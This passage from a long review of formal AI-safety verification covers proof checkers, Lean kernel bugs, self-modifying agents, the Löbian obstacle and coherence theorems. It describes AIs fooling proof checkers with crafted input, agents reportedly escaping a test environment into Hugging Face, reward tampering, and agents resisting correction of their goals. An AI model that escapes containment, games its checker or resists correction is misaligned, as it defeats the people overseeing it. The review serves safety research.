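Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the complaint that the world is too complex to model. If an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, they argue, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI trying to take over needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while a safety proof has to cover every harmful sequence of events the AI might set off. They argue more convincingly that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

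Omohundro answered Dickson at length in the discussion below *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. On the halting problem, Omohundro gave much the same answer as CSER. He also argued that physicists have a complete account of the laws that govern everyday life, and that engineers have formal models that rest on it. Another participant replied with an example from software, where the laws are fully known, and asked how anyone could prove that a program's ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. It is feasible to prove that a program does what its author wants, but proving that it harms nothing else is harder because it requires a description of everything else.

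Omohundro's solution is to verify the database server too. When asked whether one could prove that something like a human brain always acts safely, Omohundro said the aim was to make infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. That is a more modest goal than the one in the 2023 paper, which discussed an AI that provably never lies. A hostile AI might also secretly build its own infrastructure. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem, and said the full design required every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure.

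Infrastructure also has human users. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann, another of Dalrymple's co-authors, suggested that the approach suits AIs that might be too manipulative for people to deal with directly. A commenter asked how anyone would write a specification that rules out exploiting human psychology.

### Where the risk goes after a proof

If engineers do have a model and a specification, a finite proof can cover infinitely many steps. Imagine a program that sets a counter to 0, adds 2 at every step, and opens Pérez-Acle's safe only if the counter is odd. The counter starts even and adding 2 keeps it even, so the safe never opens. The counter's being even is an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) recommends designing any system that contains an AI agent so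 that it has a safety proof before it is deployed.

Tegmark and Omohundro think that if a program has no proof of safety, hostile AIs will very likely find a weakness to exploit. Kang and Kim point out that some safe programs can't be proved safe in a given theory, and these programs have no weakness to find. Still, a defender who fails to find a proof can't tell whether the program has a weakness.

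Where there is a proof, Kang and Kim argue, the risk moves to four places:

- The verifier may accept something that is not a proof.
- The theory, meaning the axioms and rules of the proof, may be inconsistent and so prove falsehoods.
- The mathematical definitions may fail to capture what people mean by safety.
- The schema, their name for the correspondence between the symbols in the proof and the real system, may be wrong.

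The theory is the least of these worries. Suppose some axioms prove that a program never opens the safe, but the program opens it at step 500. Anyone can confirm that with a finite calculation, and the same axioms are strong enough to prove the calculation's result. They would then prove both that the safe opens and that it doesn't. So a false proof of safety would expose a contradiction in axioms that, as Kang and Kim note, logicians have studied for a century.

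Verifiers have a worse record. People and AIs write proofs in the programming language Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks them. Between July and September 2026, Lean's developers fixed several errors that would have let the kernel accept a proof of anything. Patrick Hulin found one with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes of Lean (2026). A few days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. It exploited another error in the kernel, which the developers fixed within an hour of the report, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

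In September, Lean's developers fixed three more flaws that allowed false proofs, all found by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI using the company's internal models. Errors outside the kernel can also mislead people. The security company Trail of Bits (2026) showed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* that a fault in how Lean handled strings of text caused it to mark a short, nonsensical proof of the theorem as correct.

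The three errors from September all require input deliberately built to exploit them, so they pose little risk to mathematicians checking their own work. But Tegmark and Omohundro want people to accept proofs from AIs they don't trust, and a superintelligence trying to get past the checker would build such input. Although no AI can prove a false theorem, one may find an invalid proof that a particular checker accepts.

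The usual defence is to run several checkers written by different people, which helps but can still fail. The independent checker nanoda did not have the error behind the Collatz "disproof", but, according to Lean's report, Kumar got past it through an unrelated bug. Nanoda also shared one of the September errors. Even so, it is better to have to trust the checker than the AI, because the checker is one small program used for every proof, and each repair protects all later proofs.

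In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a closed environment escaped through a service for fetching software packages and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kang and Kim locate this failure in the schema. A proof that the environment was secure could have been valid and still useless if its model treated the service only as a way to fetch packages.

### Cheaper proofs, the same gap

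When Tegmark and Omohundro wrote their paper, they thought the hardest steps were writing code to a specification and proving that the code met it. People had verified an entire operating-system kernel, but only with enormous effort. In the 2024 discussion, Omohundro relayed a forecast that by 2026 AI would prove theorems as well as someone with a doctorate.

That forecast has been accurate so far. In October 2026 OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had given about 4,000 problems. Many came with proofs in Lean. AI has also made verified software easier to produce. A presentation by Lean in June described how a general-purpose AI had rewritten zlib, a widely used data compression program, and proved the new version correct.

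Dickson expected AI to help with proving but objected that modelling and specification would remain hard, and that objection has held up too. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Kiran Gopinathan (2026) tested a verified version of zlib with many unusual inputs and found two faults. One let an attacker make the program stop working, which the specification did not rule out. The other was in the runtime, the underlying code that Lean programs need in order to run, which the proof had assumed to be sound. Neither fault contradicted the theorem. In Kang and Kim's terms, the first was in the definitions and the second was between the model and the machine.

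This is the specification gap, and it is much wider for a superintelligence than for zlib. It takes one line to state that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original, but nobody has a similar line for "never gives harmful advice". Dalrymple and colleagues explain that whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the world. A specification could instead forbid advice that the AI believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

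Dalrymple and colleagues suggest also using AI to propose specifications and to find cases where two candidates disagree. Somebody must still decide which candidate is right in those cases, and Tegmark and Omohundro want people to do that. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make that decision easier, and a prover will prove that a system meets a wrong specification as readily as a right one.

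### Accurate, trusted and human-level

If people can't verify a superintelligence themselves, they might ask a very capable AI to do it and rely on the answer. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that this arrangement has a limit. They consider an AI system $A$ that answers questions or says "don't know", and they define three properties:

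- $A$ is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- $A$ is *trusted* by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate.
- $A$ is *human-level* if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, $A$ has at least some chance of solving it too.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system has all three. The task in their main proof is to decide whether a program is "well-behaved", meaning that it always halts. In the simplest version, $A$ always finishes and gives the same answer to the same question. They build a program $G$ that asks $A$ about $G$ itself. $G$ then runs forever if $A$ answers "well-behaved" and halts at once otherwise.

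1. Suppose $A$ answers "well-behaved". Then $G$ runs for ever and the answer is wrong, so an accurate $A$ never gives it.
2. Since $A$ does not give that answer, $G$ stops at once. So $G$ is well-behaved.
3. People who trust $A$ can follow the first two steps, and they thereby prove that $G$ is well-behaved.
4. $A$ can never say so. People have solved a problem that $A$ cannot solve, and $A$ is not human-level.

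In the full proof, the program inspects a record of $A$'s reasoning instead of running $A$, so the proof also covers systems that answer at random or never finish. A variant replaces running for ever with entering a harmful state. It shows that if an accurate and trusted checker always finishes and does no harm itself, it will fail to certify some program that people can prove harmless.

Pérez-Acle's contrary programs work in much the same way. Panigrahy and Sharan add the comparison with people, which depends on how they treat trust. The people in step 3 assume that $A$ is accurate without proving it, and the definition lets them count the result as a proof. Without the assumption, they have proved only "if $A$ is accurate, then $G$ is well-behaved", and nothing in the theorem prevents $A$ from proving that too. If everybody stopped trusting $A$, the theorem would no longer apply to it,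 even though $A$ itself would be unchanged.

$A$ can't assume its own accuracy because of Löb's theorem, a general limit on self-trust that also applies to people. Suppose a program halts exactly when Alice does not say that it will. If Alice never errs, she can't say that it halts, but Bob can if he trusts her. By this standard, Alice falls short of human-level reasoning, and so does anyone else about whom someone could write such a program. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not claiming that human reasoning is superior to AI. If $A$ is a checker, people can give $G$ to a second checker, which will have its own blind spot for a different program.

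The result also depends heavily on the requirement that the system never err. A system that answered "well-behaved" about $G$ would be wrong about one program, which was written to make it err, and could be right about every other. Panigrahy and Sharan therefore prove a second theorem for systems that need only be calibrated. Here $A$ may randomize its answers, but if it says "halts" with some probability $p$ above zero, the program's real chance of halting must be within 0.25 of $p$. Their new program runs $A$ on its own code many times, estimates whether $p$ is above one half, and does the opposite. If $p$ is above one half, the program almost always runs for ever. If $p$ is below one half but not zero, it almost always halts. If $p$ is exactly one half, it halts at most a tenth of the time. In all three cases, the program's chance of halting differs from $p$ by more than 0.25, so a calibrated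 $A$ must always abstain on this program, which then halts with probability at least 0.99.

This relaxes accuracy less than the word "calibrated" suggests, because Panigrahy and Sharan require $A$ to be roughly right about every program. Calibration usually means being reliable on average. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%, and can still be badly wrong about a particular day. The theorem does not cover a system that is calibrated only in this usual sense.

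$G$ also has to contain or consult the system that judges it. Like Pérez-Acle's contrary programs, it is a worst case that somebody has to write on purpose. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge this limit but suggest, more speculatively, that programs may well consult general-purpose AIs in this way. Many programs already consult an AI, but an engineer who wants a certificate has no reason to write one that contradicts the verdict. If somebody did submit such a program, an accurate checker would abstain and a cautious operator would refuse to run it, losing one harmless program.

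## Would safety survive a system rewriting itself?

A proof of safety applies to a program as written, but a superintelligence might rewrite itself. Pessimists expect a self-improving system to lose any safety guarantee it started with, either by making a mistake in one of many rewrites or by replacing its goal with an easier one. Omohundro argued in 2008 that a capable agent will instead protect its goal from change, because it is more likely to achieve the goal if its later versions still pursue it. This is reassuring only if the original goal was right.

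### Would an agent keep its goal?

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned Omohundro's argument into theorems and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. At each step in the paper's model, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function its next version will have. The paper's example is a chess program that receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. The program discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

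What the program does with the bug depends on how it weights future rewards. Suppose rewards lose a tenth of their value with each move, so that a steady reward of 1 is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. If the program keeps its utility function, its expected reward averages 0.5 per move, worth 5 in total. If it makes the change, its new utility function will rate all moves equally, and its actual reward will fall to 0.1 per move, worth 1 in total.

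- A *hedonistic* agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then. It values the change at 10 and makes it.
- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function, but predicts its later moves as if it had changed nothing. It values both options at 5, so it may damage itself by accident.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, and predicts correctly how its changed self would play. It values the change at 1 and keeps its goal.

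Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy makes only harmless changes to itself. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that an agent will not modify itself if it makes such changes only when it strictly gains from them. That condition restrains even the ignorant agent, because it rules out a change that is merely as good as no change.

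Omohundro's claim therefore held under narrower conditions, and the theorem leaves some problems unsolved. A realistic chess program won't change its utility function, but it might tamper with the chessboard program to make it report wins. If people gave it the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct that goal, for the same reason it would protect a good one. The model also assumes that the agent knows how each change will affect its later behaviour, which an agent designing something cleverer than itself usually won't know.

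### Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

An agent might still trust a smarter successor on general grounds, as people trust a calculator without knowing the answer in advance. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff required that an agent be able to trust its successor without predicting exactly what the successor will do, and called this the Vingean principle.

The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let $T$ be a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic, and write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". Löb's theorem is

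$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi,$$

where $\vdash$ means "proves". In words, $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true" only when it can prove $\varphi$ anyway.

This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, and add "not $\varphi$" to $T$ as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that $T$ does not prove $\varphi$. But if $T$ does not prove $\varphi$, adding "not $\varphi$" to it causes no contradiction. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since "not $\varphi$" contradicts $T$, $T$ proves $\varphi$.

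Suppose an agent acts only when $T$ proves that the action is safe, and it is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule using $T$.

1. The agent can't foresee which action the successor will take. It does know that before taking any action $b$, the successor will have found a proof in $T$ of the sentence "if the successor does $b$, the result is safe". Call this sentence $\varphi_b$.
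2. To approve the successor, the agent has to get from "$T$ proves $\varphi_b$" to $\varphi_b$ itself. So $T$ must prove $\Box\varphi_b \rightarrow \varphi_b$ for every action the successor might take.
3. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves this only if it already proves $\varphi_b$. The agent would have to establish the safety of every such action in advance, and then it would gain little from having a cleverer successor.

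This is the Löbian obstacle. Adding general self-trust to $T$ as an axiom does not help, because a theory that proved $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ for every sentence would prove it for "0 = 1", and would therefore prove 0 = 1.

An agent that relies only on proofs in $T$ cannot approve a successor that does the same, even if that successor is its own future self. The successor may still be safe, and people who believe that $T$ is sound can conclude that it is. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe an agent's future self as another part of its environment. In their account, people who build a very intelligent AI face the same problem, which they call robust delegation.

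### The repairs and what they cost

An agent can get around the obstacle by building a successor that uses a weaker theory than its own. For example, $T_1$ could be a theory $T_0$ plus the assumption that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, with $T_2$ built from $T_1$ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses $T_{100}$ can approve a successor that uses $T_{99}$, which can approve one that uses $T_{98}$, but the chain ends after 100 rewrites. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls this descent the "Löbian obstacle". However, according to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power.

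Another repair weakens the agent's knowledge of itself. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), agents do not always know whether they know something, which blocks a necessary step in the proof of Löb's theorem. The drawback is that such an agent can't always confirm that it has the knowledge it is acting on.

Most later work no longer requires proof. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues that requiring it gains little, because any proof about the outside world rests on assumed probabilities and is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

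In the same year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way for a system to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the result as a "loophole" in a theorem of Alfred Tarski's. Tarski had proved in 1936 that a consistent theory of this kind cannot define truth for its own language, because it could then construct the Liar sentence. The new system obeys a softer rule:

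$$a < P(\varphi) < b \ \Rightarrow\ P(\text{“}a < P(\varphi) < b\text{”}) = 1.$$

If the system's probability for $\varphi$ lies strictly between two numbers, the system is certain that it does. Consider a sentence $G$ that amounts to "$P(G)$ is less than one half". If $P(G)$ were less than one half, the system would be certain of that, and so certain of $G$, which would make $P(G)$ equal to 1. If $P(G)$ were more than one half, the same reasoning would make it 0. Both are contradictions, so $P(G)$ is exactly one half, and the system remains unsure on which side of one half its own probability lies. The system avoids the paradox by giving up perfectly precise self-knowledge. Christiano and his co-authors proved that such probabilities exist, but Demski and colleagues note that the system is not computationally feasible, which is the greater drawback.

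### Trusting one's later beliefs

Three years later, in *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and other MIRI researchers published a method that a computer can run, at least in principle. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains it as a stock market. A share in a mathematical sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the market price is the system's probability for it. The system is a logical inductor if no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

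One consequence of this condition is that if a fast program can generate a series of true statements, a logical inductor learns to believe them before it can prove them. Otherwise, a trader would profit by buying them at low prices. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might begin to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them. In the same way, a logical inductor learns to expect that the theory it works from, if consistent, will produce no contradiction within any stated length of time, which is a limited form of the trust that Gödel and Löb ruled out for proofs.

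It also comes to trust its own later beliefs. The obvious way to state this would be

$$P_{\text{now}}(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p) \ \ge\ p.$$

If the system learns that it will later give a sentence $\varphi$ a probability above $p$, it should give $\varphi$ at least probability $p$ today. But this fails for a sentence such as "my later probability for this sentence is below $p$", because on learning that the later probability is above $p$, the system knows that the sentence is false. Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem therefore replaces exact knowledge of whether the later probability exceeds $p$ with a signal that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as that probability passes $p$. With this change the inequality holds, up to an error that shrinks to zero over time.

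So the Löbian obstacle does not apply to every kind of reasoner, but the replacement for proof is much weaker. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm wastes resources and makes no decisions, and that its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. A system that rewrites itself, however, needs to know whether its next rewrite is safe. The theorem also covers only the beliefs of the same algorithm after more thinking, so it offers no assurance about a successor with a new design or goal.

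Demski and colleagues studied decisions, which the earlier work had left out. They define trust as one agent not preferring to modify another when given the chance. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which roughly means taking the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning their situation. In the most realistic of their main theorems, such an agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself. The agent knows that its later self will follow the same decision rule, but not which action that rule will select.

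Demski and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are strong. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one situation. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it knew the choice, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. And an agent with no strict preference for a change may still be indifferent to it, like the ignorant chess program.

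A follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops the assumption that modifications are a separate class of actions whose effects are certain. In its model, every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation, according to Demski's *Understanding Trust project update*. Demski has since turned to a problem closer to what AI companies do. As MATS's *Abram Demski* describes it, one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, another represents AI progress, and the problem is to determine when the first should trust the second.

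### Can an algorithm certify the next version?

So far, the agent has had to judge its own successor. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Jose Pascual Gumbau asks whether an outside algorithm could do this instead. Gumbau concludes that, for a fixed system, no general verifier can at once be always right, pass every safe system and finish in reasonable time.

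Gumbau models a changing system with a rule that turns any program into its next version and makes at least one safe program unsafe. Gumbau proves that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the program and its next version have the same safety status, either both safe or both unsafe. If the rule depends only on what a program does, then whether the status stays the same also depends only on what the program does, and Rice's theorem applies.

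Gumbau also concludes that no algorithm can predict whether the next version will be safe, even if it knows that the present one is, and that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have lasting certification. The paper's own example contradicts the first conclusion as a general claim. In that example, a program is "safe" if it answers every input. The rewriting rule keeps the program's answer to input 0 and makes it run for ever on all other inputs, so every next version is unsafe. Anyone who knows that the present version is safe can therefore predict, without any calculation, that the next will be unsafe. The question is undecidable only because the present version's status may be unknown.

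The conclusion is true for other rules. Suppose a program has a list of jobs, it counts as safe if the first job finishes, and each rewrite deletes the first job. Knowing that the first job finishes doesn't help predict whether the second will, and Turing's theorem shows that no algorithm can predict this for every program.

The second conclusion also fails as a general claim. A counterexample keeps the meaning of "safe" from Gumbau's example but uses a rule that adds 1 to every answer, except that if the answer to input 0 is 0, the next version never answers anything. This rule meets all the conditions of the theorem. A program that begins by answering 1 to everything will answer 2 in its next version, then 3, and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, but a one-line proof shows that every version is safe, because an answer that starts at 1 and only increases is never 0.

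Gumbau also objects to the proposal by Melo and colleagues to rely on machines that always halt. Exhaustive checking works in principle for one finite system, but a system that rewrites itself keeps moving to new configurations, and the guarantee would have to cover them all. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the statements that are true of every finite structure. This is a fair objection to exhaustive checking as a universal method, but it does not rule out a proof for one design, like the one-line proof for the program that adds 1 to its answers. A more direct problem for the proposal is that a rewrite might remove the step limit that makes the machine halt.

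### Accepting only changes that come with a proof

A developer could require a proof, before every rewrite, that the new version meets a fixed safety specification. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Everitt and colleagues describe, has a similar requirement. It can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Suppose that a proof checker accepts only valid proofs, that the theory they rely on proves only true statements, and that the system cannot run a new version without the checker's approval. Then every version meets the specification, no matter how many rewrites there are or how much they change the system.

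Gumbau objects that this arrangement blocks safe changes whose proofs are too long, makes the system wait while the checker works, and has no general guarantee that the check is correct. The first two are real drawbacks, and a developer in a race might not accept them. The third is a reason to distrust a particular checker, like the versions of Lean's kernel that had errors. It doesn't follow from the undecidability theorem, because a checker that may reject safe programs doesn't have to solve the undecidable problem.

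Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this arrangement either, as long as the checker stays the same. The people who install it can trust its theory from outside, and the system never has to prove that the theory is sound. The obstacle returns if the system tries to replace the checker with a better one. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* suggests restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite, or letting a successor think but not act. Both limit self-improvement. People would also have to keep the power to repair the checker while denying it to a system that may be much cleverer than they are.

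The same arrangement answers part of Gumbau's argument about supervisors. If one AI supervises another, a third supervises the second, and so on, there is always one at the top that nobody has certified. The theorem assumes that every supervisor also rewrites itself, in a way that could make a safe program unsafe. Gumbau argues that a supervisor must be as powerful as the system it audits, since a weaker one sees only part of the system's behaviour. For example, if the tests of version $t$ cover inputs 0 to $t$, each version could handle those inputs safely and every later input unsafely. The system would then pass every test, even though no version of it was safe.

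That works against any supervisor that judges a system only by a limited number of its answers. A proof checker instead checks a proof about the system's code, so it can stay simple and never needs to rewrite itself. The chain of supervisors can end with the proof checker for any property that people can specify and the system can prove.

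## Must a very capable agent maximize a utility function?

A fixed proof checker can hold a self-improving system to limits that people have specified, but those limits would be easier to rely on if the system did not want to remove them. Many pessimists expect that it would want to, because they think any sufficiently intelligent agent will come to maximize the expected value of some utility function. Omohundro (2008) argued that self-improving systems will be driven to represent their goals as utility functions. If the pessimists are right, a self-improving agent will treat any built-in limit or habit of deferring to people as an inconsistency and remove it, unless it is part of the agent's utility function.

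*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) gives an example of how a limit can count as an inconsistency. An agent has an absolute duty not to kill, but it rounds very small risks of killing down to zero, since otherwise it could not even drive to a shop. It values lives but has no duty to save them. It is pointing a revolver with 100 chambers, one of them loaded, at a woman called Amber. If the first chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger would kill Amber, and not pulling it would let many other people die. If the bullet is in any other chamber, pulling the trigger would only frighten her.

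If the agent knew the first chamber was loaded, its duty would stop it from pulling the trigger. If it knew the first chamber was empty, it would not pull the trigger either, because that would frighten Amber for nothing. But if it doesn't know, and it rounds a 1% risk down to zero, it pulls the trigger for the sake of the people it might save. An agent that maximized the expected value of the results would never refuse in both cases and then agree when it didn't know which case it was in.

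### The argument from waste

Omohundro's example of an inconsistent agent is someone who prefers being in Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and who will therefore waste a lot of time on taxi rides. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives a similar example with pizza. A customer prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The customer pays a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then accepts a free swap to onion and another to mushroom, ending up with the original slice and a penny less. A money pump is a series of trades like this, each acceptable to the agent but together leaving it worse off by its own standards.

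The same can happen with quantities. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades all 8 apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She now has 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing. Her trades don't fit any fixed exchange rate, because she gave 4 apples for each orange and then traded oranges away for 2 or 3 apples each.

Yudkowsky generalizes from such cases to a large family of "coherence theorems", which are supposed to show that an agent either acts as if it had consistent utilities and probabilities or wastes something it values. He grants that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but adds that an AI would still look consistent to people if its mistakes were too subtle for them to notice.

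### The theorem and its axioms

The best known of these theorems is the one John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. Write $X \succsim Y$ if the agent likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$, and $X \succ Y$ if it strictly prefers $X$. The lottery $pX + (1-p)Z$ gives $X$ with probability $p$ and $Z$ otherwise. There are four axioms:

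- *Completeness*: for any $X$ and $Y$, either $X \succsim Y$ or $Y \succsim X$, or both.
- *Transitivity*: if $X \succsim Y$ and $Y \succsim Z$, then $X \succsim Z$.
- *Independence*: if $X \succ Y$, then $pX + (1-p)Z \succ pY + (1-p)Z$ for every $Z$ and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1.
- *Continuity*: if $X \succ Y \succ Z$, then there are $p$ and $q$ strictly between 0 and 1 such that $pX + (1-p)Z \succ Y \succ qX + (1-q)Z$.

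An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function $U$ such that

$$X \succsim Y \iff \sum_o X(o)\,U(o) \ \ge\ \sum_o Y(o)\,U(o),$$

where $X(o)$ is the probability that $X$ gives to outcome $o$. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, published a machine-checked proof in Lean for finite sets of outcomes, so the only thing left to dispute is whether a capable agent would satisfy the axioms.

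The axioms don't mention trades or losses, and the theorem doesn't show that an agent that violates the axioms will lose anything. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, checked the results that writers on AI had cited and found none that shows such an agent will lose anything.

| Result | What it constrains | Does it involve an avoidable loss? |
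|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Preferences | No |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief | No |
| Dutch book arguments | Degrees of belief | Yes, but they put no constraint on preferences |
| Complete class theorem | Policies for acting on observations | Yes, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The mistake was common even among sceptics. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critical review of Omohundro's argument, describes von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as proof that any agent not maximizing expected utility is exploitable. Its only objection is that being exploitable would not necessarily drive an AI to become a maximizer.

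Thornley's post denied a specific claim, that every agent that is not a maximizer will waste something in some situation. One commenter called the post's title plainly wrong, since the theorems it discusses are real theorems about coherence. That complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't rescue the argument that a very capable agent must maximize a utility function, because the commenter did not produce a theorem that proves the claim Thornley denied.

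### A money pump for an agent that can't decide

Money-pump arguments might still support each axiom individually. The dispute has centred on completeness, which the mathematician Robert Aumann described in 1962 as perhaps the most questionable of the axioms.

There are two ways to have no preference between two things. Someone who is indifferent between two pots that each contain $10 will prefer the first if a dollar is added to it. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap, and the completeness axiom rules it out.

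Let $A$ be the egg, $A^+$ the egg with a dollar, and $B$ the album. The agent prefers $A^+$ to $A$ and can't rank $B$ against either. It starts with $A^+$.

1. A trader offers $B$ for $A^+$. The agent doesn't prefer $A^+$ to $B$, so it may accept.
2. The trader then offers $A$ for $B$. The agent doesn't prefer $B$ to $A$, so it may accept again.
3. The agent now has the egg without the dollar, though it could have kept both.

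The agent may accept both offers, but its preferences don't require it to. Thornley suggests that it never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. When it took the album, it turned down the egg plus the dollar. The egg alone is worse than the egg plus the dollar, so the agent keeps the album. Since it doesn't prefer the egg to the album, it gives up nothing by refusing the egg.

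Thornley proves that this rule never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down $X$, and the rule now forbids $Y$ because it is worse than $X$, leaving only $Z$, which is worse than $Y$. By transitivity, $Z$ is also worse than $X$, so everything the agent could get by continuing was worse than $X$. An agent that looked ahead would have taken $X$. Without foresight, the agent might lose by following the rule, but a perfect maximizer might also lose if it sells something today without knowing it will want it back tomorrow.

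Thornley says the rule defeats every money pump for completeness, but as worded it doesn't cover one case. Suppose the agent starts with the plain egg and can swap it for the album, then the album for the egg with the dollar. If it keeps the plain egg, it gives up a certain dollar without breaking the rule, because it had not yet turned down anything better. Thornley raises this case against John Wentworth's rule that an agent trades only for things it strictly prefers. To avoid both losses, the agent can compare whole plans at the start, choose one that is not worse than any other, and stick to it.

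Under such rules, an agent that has given up $A^+$ for $B$ will refuse to trade $B$ for $A$, just as if it preferred the album to the egg. The more options it has turned down, the less its gaps may affect what it does. This could be a problem for anyone who wants to use gaps for safety, as Thornley later proposed for AIs that accept shutdown.

### Gustafsson's reply and the cost of gaps

In a 2022 book on money pumps, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson tried to show that an agent with gaps must lose, not just that it may. Gustafsson assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen. Swapping the album for the plain egg then cannot be irrational, since the agent doesn't prefer the album. But the two trades together are irrational, so the first trade must be irrational. From this, Gustafsson derives a general requirement to take $A^+$ whenever the alternative is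 a later choice between $A$ and $B$. Gustafsson then constructs a series of offers in which an agent with gaps is certain to lose if it follows this requirement.

Thornley replies that an argument about what is rational doesn't predict what an AI will do. An AI that remembers what it turned down violates Gustafsson's assumption without losing anything. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) suspects that the money pump for completeness is a good guide to how AIs will behave, but doesn't argue for this.

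If the objection to incomplete preferences is that they cause waste, Thornley has the better case, because an agent that wastes nothing has no reason to change its preferences. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms also assume completeness, so they don't work against an agent whose preferences are incomplete.

Gaps in an agent's preferences cause another problem, which *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman, 2023) illustrates with fruit. A shopper wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. The shopper can't rank gaining 4 apples and losing 2 oranges against making no trade, and can't rank gaining 4 oranges and losing 2 apples against it either. Someone then offers to toss a coin to decide which trade takes place. On average the shopper gains one apple and one orange, which is clearly an improvement. But whichever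 way the coin lands, the shopper gets a trade they don't prefer to making none.

A shopper who prefers the coin toss prefers a gamble to the status quo without preferring any of its possible results to the status quo. Lederman proves that an agent with enough options of this kind must give up the independence axiom to avoid ever having such a preference. Someone who judged 100 such offers one at a time and refused them all would also forgo, on average, 100 apples and 100 oranges. Lederman keeps the gaps in preferences and develops a theory of choice without the usual independence axiom. The result therefore makes gaps less attractive, but it doesn't show that a capable agent must close them.

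### Does it pay to obey the axioms?

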